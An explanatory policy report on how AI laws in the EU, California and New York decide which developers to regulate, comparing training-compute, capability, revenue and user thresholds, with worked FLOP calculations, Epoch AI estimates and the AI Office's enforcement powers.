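# Regulatory scrutiny of the largest AI companies: model power or company size

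## What can a law use to decide which AI companies to watch?

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have passed laws for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Every such law needs a trigger, a condition that determines which developers it covers. Some triggers concern the model, such as the computing power used to build it. Others concern the company, such as its yearly revenue, and most recent American laws combine the two. A developer that meets the trigger may have to test its models, publish safety plans and answer official questions, while one that falls just short may have no duties under the law.

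Regulators need some way to narrow the field, because there are many AI companies and few officials to watch them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the industry, counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025. Few of them train their own large models, but officials would still have to find the ones that do. In Europe this job falls to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission with sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office had a little over 140 staff in 2026, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to an official reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units handling compliance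 and the risks of advanced models had 71 staff that August, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The group Pour Demain thinks this is too few and recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### Models, training and the frontier

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. A developer trains it in two stages. In pretraining, a computer processes text representing nearly the entire internet and adjusts the model until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, for example by rewarding good answers. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Third Way's *What Are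 Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

Few organisations develop frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number at five to ten firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Of the 95 notable models the AI Index lists for 2025, companies built 87 on their own and universities built one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Stanford HAI warns that the underlying list is hand-picked, not a census, so the counts show which organisations are active more than which are ahead.

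Model power and company size usually go together because models tend to get more capable as developers train them with more compute, and compute costs money. According to Caputo (2025), this meant regulators could track scarce resources to see which companies were scaling up, roughly predict what the next models would be able to do, and concentrate on big companies that could bear the regulatory burden. Under those conditions, it hardly matters whether a law uses model power or company size, since both identify the same few companies.

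But a company's size and the power of its models can differ, and Caputo already saw increasing evidence in 2025 that the era of ever-larger pretraining was ending. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It still achieved comparable results on several benchmarks, through careful selection and cleaning of its training data. Those results don't establish that the two models are equally capable, but they do show that a modest organisation can get closer to the frontier than its budget would suggest. Conversely, a bank or a supermarket chain can have vast revenue and do nothing with AI beyond a few experiments.

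### Four kinds of trigger

Legislators have four main options.

A **compute threshold** covers a model, or its developer, once training passes a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), while American laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26.

A **capability threshold** depends on what a model can do. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. Some developers also use capability thresholds voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that applies stronger security and tighter release controls to models that reach a certain capability.

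A **size threshold** is based on a characteristic of the company, such as its revenue. California counts a developer as a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A threshold could instead use spending on AI development, which tends to be preferred by advocates of entity-based regulation, where a company is covered because of its own characteristics.

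A **user threshold** depends on how many people or businesses use a service. No major AI law uses a user threshold alone, but the AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and one sign of reach is having 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The fullest official discussion of these options is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American law has many such thresholds; for example, the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The report sorts thresholds into four levels, which match the four kinds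 of trigger fairly well, and gives a precedent for each level from another field.

| Trigger | Level in the California Report | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Developer | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries |
| Compute | Cost | Plants that could emit more than a set tonnage of air pollutants need a permit |
| Capability | Model | Accessible parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
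| Users | Impact | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties |

Each of these is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks rise gradually while a threshold cuts at one point, so two nearly identical developers can fall on opposite sides of it. They add that a threshold has to rest on what people can count, even when nobody can fully measure the underlying danger. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, and that definitions with nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. These problems don't make proxies illegitimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, accept that the law relies on proxies all the time, but they think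 compute is a bad one.

The California Report advises legislators to start by matching a law's threshold to its purpose. If the aim is to protect start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue makes sense. If the aim is to prevent misuse, evaluations of what the model can do fit better. If the worry is large-scale disruption, the number of users is more relevant. Much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from disagreement about what the law is for, which better measurements won't resolve.

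Practical constraints can conflict with the ideal match. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can evaluate the model only once the model exists, and can count users only after release. A law on how developers handle training data can hardly use a trigger that nobody can check until after deployment. Experts may also disagree about how to test for a dangerous capability. Outsiders need a way to check whether a rule applies, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that widespread non-compliance may follow when companies alone make that judgment. Outsiders can rerun a risk evaluation, but they may need access to data on the machines that did the training to confirm a compute figure. Revenue is easier to use because companies already keep accounts and last year's figure exists before this year's model does, but it is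 a very poor measure of danger.

The report advises against generic size thresholds. A small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively few employees when the report came out in June 2025. A size threshold would also catch large companies in other industries that were only trying AI out. According to the report, compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations and observed impact look promising but need better measurement first. The report's warning about size concerns "customary" business measures that ignore the specifics of AI, so much of it would not apply to a threshold based on AI spending. California's statute applies its revenue test only to companies that have already passed a compute threshold, so it does not cover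 a supermarket chain with no large model of its own.

### The trigger is not the duty

A law's trigger determines which companies it covers, but their duties are a separate choice and need not be of the same kind as the trigger. Legislators could combine a size trigger with a capability duty by covering every developer with revenue above some figure and requiring each one to test whether its new models could help with biological weapons. They could also use the compute behind a single model as the trigger and impose duties on the whole company, such as vetting employees who might steal or sabotage its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this second combination as blurring the line between regulating models and regulating companies.

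Which companies a law covers is a separate question from what it requires of them. Saying that a law "regulates the biggest companies" may mean only that small ones are exempt. It leaves open whether the big ones must publish a document once a year or ask permission before each release. A single law can also have several tiers of requirements. Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, while providers of models with systemic risk must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

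Companies face scrutiny both from duties written into a statute and from inquiries, investigations and orders that regulators have discretion over. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission "may request" documents and information from a provider (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 91*). It can therefore send a request to one company and not to another with identical duties.

The AI Office first used this power in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies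 that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Model power evidently mattered for the first set. The second set singled out companies for failing to publish the summaries, which has no necessary connection to model power or company size.

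### Two ways to get the line wrong

A trigger can cover too much or too little. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the standard definitions. A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, judged by the regulation's own objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. His examples, drawn from attempts to define AI, show that one definition can make both mistakes. Defining AI as any system able to achieve goals would include programs that play board games, but would exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals, even though regulators should worry about it.

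A law that covers too many developers burdens those who pose little danger and uses up officials' time, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as one of the scarcest resources in AI regulation. If the law misses a risky developer, that developer has no duties under it, and the regulator may not even find out that the developer exists.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, shows how drafters trade the risk of covering too many developers against the risk of covering too few. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test was meant to include future models that reach the same ability with less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more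 than $100 million to train. As LawAI explains, the cost condition changed nothing at first, because any model above the threshold already cost that much. It would have mattered later, as computing got cheaper and ordinary developers began to cross 10^26. Adding a condition with "or" can only widen coverage and adding one with "and" can only narrow it, so reducing either risk increases the other.

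This gets harder over time because "frontier" has two meanings. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A fixed threshold gradually comes to cover many models far behind the state of the art. To avoid this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a moving threshold that counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But a model then stops counting as frontier once its rivals are far enough ahead, even though it is no less dangerous than when it was released.

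Developers can also act to stay below a threshold. American financial institutions have to report transactions above $10,000. Toner and Fist recall that many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones, and they expect AI developers facing strict duties above a compute threshold to find similarly creative ways to account for their compute.

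## How well does training compute identify powerful models?

Developers' room for creative accounting depends on how they, and anyone checking their figures, count training compute.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. During training, a computer runs each piece of text forward through the model to get a prediction, then works backward to adjust the parameters. In a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the forward step takes about two operations per parameter and the backward step about four. That gives the standard approximation:

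C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Doubling the tokens to 30 trillion raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 without adding parameters would take about 167 trillion tokens.

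Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include calculations for several small, unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 times as much compute.

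The developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips actually reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% use, that is about 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about 77 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

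The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so an honest developer could report a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using training compute to identify powerful models. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute increases. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. People also rely on them more, so their failures can have worse consequences.

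Several other proxies track risk at least as well as training compute, and much of the case for using compute is practical. Developers can calculate it easily, and they can estimate it before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. A regulator can therefore learn about a model before it is trained. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing its customer used without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

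Heim and Koessler also think compute thresholds are fairly hard to dodge, since a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below one will generally end up with a weaker and less dangerous model. They say this holds if the model's architecture and training algorithm stay the same, but developers change both all the time.

They call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk of large-scale harm. They want to use it as an initial filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A law could require some precautions based on compute alone, but developers should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary. Capability tests would be a better guide than raw compute, as would "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements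 in algorithms, but both are much harder to measure.

### 10^26 in Washington, 10^25 in Brussels

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. Companies developing a model above it had to tell the government about current and planned work on the model, report how they protected its weights (the file of parameters that anyone would need to copy it), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok 3, the first model known to have passed 10^26, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Developers may still have had to report training plans while the order was in force. State legislators later reused the threshold.

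The EU set its threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal role. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has them. Because the threshold can misclassify models in both directions, the Act lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose.

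A provider must estimate the compute it will use, including later stages, before it begins the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below 10^25, it must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

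A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can contest it in the notification, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as grounds for an exemption, reasoning that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. If the provider wins, the extra duties end, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

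Those extra duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattack. They apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission takes to begin with the main pretraining run. Above the threshold, providers of open-source models also lose their exemptions from preparing technical documentation for regulators and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there.

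The duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

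The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early that year that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The first substantive amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July. The summary on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, mentions postponed duties for high-risk systems and new prohibitions, but no change to the threshold. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose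 models, including those on systemic risk, continue as planned. The threshold appears to remain 10^25.

### More capability from less training

Compute thresholds make the most sense if a model's capabilities depend mainly on its training compute. Several developments have weakened that link.

One is reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts. When legislators first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. The size of that share can determine whether a law covers a model. If the 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example is only the pretraining compute, and post-training makes up 20% of the total, then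 the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is over the EU threshold.

The AI Act counts both pretraining and post-training compute, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that researchers derived the scaling laws from pretraining compute, so nobody has comparable evidence for the combined total. They add that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model so often that someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute. The small share of compute has become a weaker reason to exclude fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The top of that range exceeds the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds. Counting post-training compute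 only partly captures these improvements, because the gain in capability can be far out of proportion to the compute that produced it.

The same problem arises when another company does the extra training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI, an AI research nonprofit, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B. A company could modify that model using over 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the EU threshold for a new model, and still stay below the one-third limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently exceed that limit, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

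Models also now use far more compute after training, when answering questions. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, works through a problem before answering, and its results on many tasks improve with more time. Thresholds based on training compute don't count this later computation. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training either mini model took more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks they probably took less than 10^25. The extra thinking time is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

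Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built the full-size o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU threshold therefore probably still covers the large reasoning models, and so the company that also makes the small ones. But it is worse at identifying which of that company's models are powerful.

Distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one, creates a similar gap. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute that trained the large model from the small model's total. They do count the compute that the large model used to generate the training text, as long as that text is private. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens for a smaller one. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so this adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the small model's total, even if its developer discards most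 of the text. Training the large model may have taken 10^26 FLOP, none of which counts. If the text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it isn't counted either, because the Commission expects that nobody could reliably tell it apart from other public text.

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less training compute. Heim and Koessler see this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion, which seems fair, but a fixed threshold still misses more capable models. Developers also use a lot of compute to find these improvements. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big labs run many experiments to test training recipes before committing to a long, costly run. The EU guidelines don't count this exploratory research toward a model's training compute. A company could use 10^26 FLOP on experiments, apply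 what it learned in a final run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and report only the final run.

Transformer also describes the reverse case. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that the other labs had made. Training compute can distinguish frontier models from hobby projects, but it is not much use for ranking frontier models.

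Falling prices cause the opposite problem by bringing ordinary models over the threshold, which the cost condition in SB 1047 was meant to prevent. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 models on the scale of GPT-4 every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 needed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so each of those models would be over the EU threshold.

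These trends make it hard to say whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same capability now takes less compute. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since the duties would otherwise fall on more developers, including poorer ones. Evidence that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless would be another reason to raise it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even frequent updates by experts would be enough, because changing the number doesn't account for capabilities that come from sources other than training compute. They concede that nobody has found a better trigger among the properties of models. They also expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass whatever compute threshold legislators choose today. If so, the threshold's worst errors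 will be missing powerful smaller models and covering a growing number of unremarkable larger ones.

### What counts as training?

Even those who accept compute as a proxy for a model's power have to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan published a list of open questions about this on 7 July 2025. The Commission's guidelines, dated 18 July, answer some of them.

| Question raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Position under the Commission's guidelines |
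|---|---|
| Does compute used to generate synthetic training data count? | Yes, including for samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? | No specific rule; in general, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Does a training technique that brings no improvement count? | Failed experiments in generating data do not; compute that directly updates the model's parameters does |
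| If a model goes on learning after release, does running it count as training? | The provider must keep counting throughout the model's life, but no rule separates learning from ordinary use |
| If a covered model discovers a better design for a new model, is the new one covered too? | No specific rule |

The gap in the last row may matter most. The guidelines leave out research compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording fits researchers who run experiments, read the results and design a better training method, but it fits much less well when an AI system does this work, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say developers are avidly trying to achieve. A regulator could then count the research compute and have a lot of it to trace, or ignore it and miss a main source of the new model's power.

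Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that questions about how to count training compute each have many possible answers, so different American states could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it. Developers would have an incentive to pick whichever method keeps them below the threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training records, which would burden both sides without improving safety.

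The guidelines show that a regulator can settle much of the list in a few pages. But they don't bind providers, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology does. The Commission also departs from Heim and Koessler's recommendations by counting post-training. Two careful people could still calculate different totals for the same model.

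Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring compute is not critical while the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and a developer that slips under the threshold with one model will go over it with the next. This reasoning works for a developer that is still scaling up, but not for one that has decided to stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and improve its models by other means.

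### How many models are above each threshold

Many developers do not publish enough detail to calculate their training compute, so independent counts rely heavily on estimates. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thinks another 22 fall below that threshold but can't rule them out. The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025, so the true number is higher by now. The list includes models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as the French company Mistral, several Chinese developers and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

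Epoch AI's estimates indicate that at least two models have passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although some accounts say that none has. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, with high confidence, and Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 in its summary of key findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a third, at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. Developers have released many large models since, so the total is probably higher.

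Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute holds for a cloud provider with access to its own records, but much less for someone who can only test the finished model. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. Where a developer gives too little detail, it often infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

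In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projected the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that smaller runs would be distributed below it much as they have been in the past. Its median forecast was about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, falling to 61 if investment stalls and rising to 528 if investment booms and spreads to many developers.

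The forecast counts training runs, so a base model and the versions a developer later makes from it count as one model. The Commission takes a similar approach, treating a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A law that counted every version separately would cover many more models. The forecast also includes only notable models, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at lower levels of compute. Epoch AI says that at 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times the number it projects.

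Epoch AI's public estimates include far fewer large models than the ten forecast for 2026. The forecast may have been too high, especially if labs now put more of their compute into experiments and post-training than into bigger pretraining runs. But most of Epoch's list predates 2026, and companies have little reason to disclose how much compute they used for training, so the shortfall is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

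The EU threshold is already far below the compute used to train the most advanced models. Grok 4 took about 50 times the 10^25 FLOP that creates the presumption, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can release older or weaker models without changing the threshold. It interprets "high-impact capabilities" relative to what the most advanced models can do at the time, and when a provider contests the presumption, it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a new model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and middling benchmark scores should therefore have a reasonable case. But the provider has to make that case itself and carry out the full set of duties in the meantime. The AI Office's small safety unit would have to judge such requests one at a time.

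## Can a law be triggered by what a model can do?

A compute threshold leaves officials to work out afterwards which of the models above it are dangerous. A capability threshold would apply only to models that can do dangerous things. If a small model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, its developer would have duties however little compute the training took, while the developer of a huge but mediocre model would have none. Nobody would need to adjust the threshold each time algorithms improved or chips got cheaper.

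In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that capability is a better guide to danger than compute, but they don't think it can replace compute. They also discuss a more direct measure, the risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An AI version might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

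Koessler and colleagues would keep compute as the first filter, then use capability tests to decide whether the developer needs more safeguards before going ahead or should pause. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for that decision, but they are still too unreliable, so for now they would mainly help set the capability thresholds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government will accept at most one extra successful biological attack per thousand years because of a model, and that ten groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 10, or one in ten thousand. The developer would estimate how much biological skill a model needs to give that much help, and set the capability threshold there. This is hard because nobody knows how many groups are trying, and if there were a hundred a year, the permitted increase would be ten times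 smaller.

Capability is still a proxy for danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well everyone else has prepared. A model that finds software flaws does less harm once companies have fixed them, so even a capability threshold can go out of date.

### Timing and disputed results

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but this matters more for some duties than others. A duty to run safety tests before release can wait for a finished model. A duty to guard the weights has to apply earlier, because a thief could copy a dangerous model the day its training ends. So does a duty to tell the government about a training run in advance. Developers can test partly trained versions and extrapolate from earlier models, but this is much less reliable than estimating compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. A legislature that wants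 early duties needs compute, or something like it, as a trigger alongside the capability test.

Tests at release can also come too early, because people keep finding new uses for a model, and new ways around its safeguards, after it is out. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's new model Fable 5, and to Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it, after officials learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting past Fable's safeguards.

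Officials and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. By the company's account, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

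Some of this disagreement is about definitions, which a statute could settle, though it couldn't settle whether a particular tester did a good job. Legislators could specify whether "capability" means what the bare model can do or what users can get out of it with the safeguards on. (The European Commission has in effect chosen the bare model, because it won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.) Legislators could also specify whether to compare a model with a fixed standard or with what is already available. Anthropic's defence relied partly on comparing its model with what was already available. That comparison makes sense for a single decision, because withdrawing one model achieves little if its rivals can do the same thing. It is risky as a general rule, because every developer could point to the others while all of their models became more dangerous.

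### The incentive not to look

Suppose a law puts duties only on developers whose models turn out to be able to help build a biological weapon. A developer that tests thoroughly may find this ability and take on the duties, while one that runs no tests has nothing to report and avoids them. Weak testing is harder to catch than no testing, because bringing out everything a model can do requires testers to phrase requests well, supply the right tools and try many times. Koessler and colleagues see a related problem with risk thresholds, which give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

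The simplest fix is to make developers test regardless of what they expect to find. The EU does this for models above 10^25 FLOP. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would require any developer above a compute threshold to submit its models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. Mandatory testing removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but it makes compute the first trigger again, so it misses small, capable models.

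Outside testers have less reason than the developer to go easy on a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do can decline. Outside testing also depends on political goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models from British testers, reportedly because it wanted to be sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

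Auditors can check the quality of a company's own testing. Several of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes third-party audits of their internal controls. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending a meeting on 3 December, where the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

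A legislature could also base coverage on what a competent tester would have found, rather than on what the developer found. Courts judge negligence in much the same way. But a court usually considers the question after the harm has happened. To act earlier, an official needs the power to declare that a model is covered, regardless of what its developer's tests showed.

### Designation below the EU threshold

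Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk based on what it can do, even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presuming that risk. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientific experts. The model's provider then has the same duties as one above the threshold. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons and no sooner than six months after the decision.

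The Commission has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
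- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

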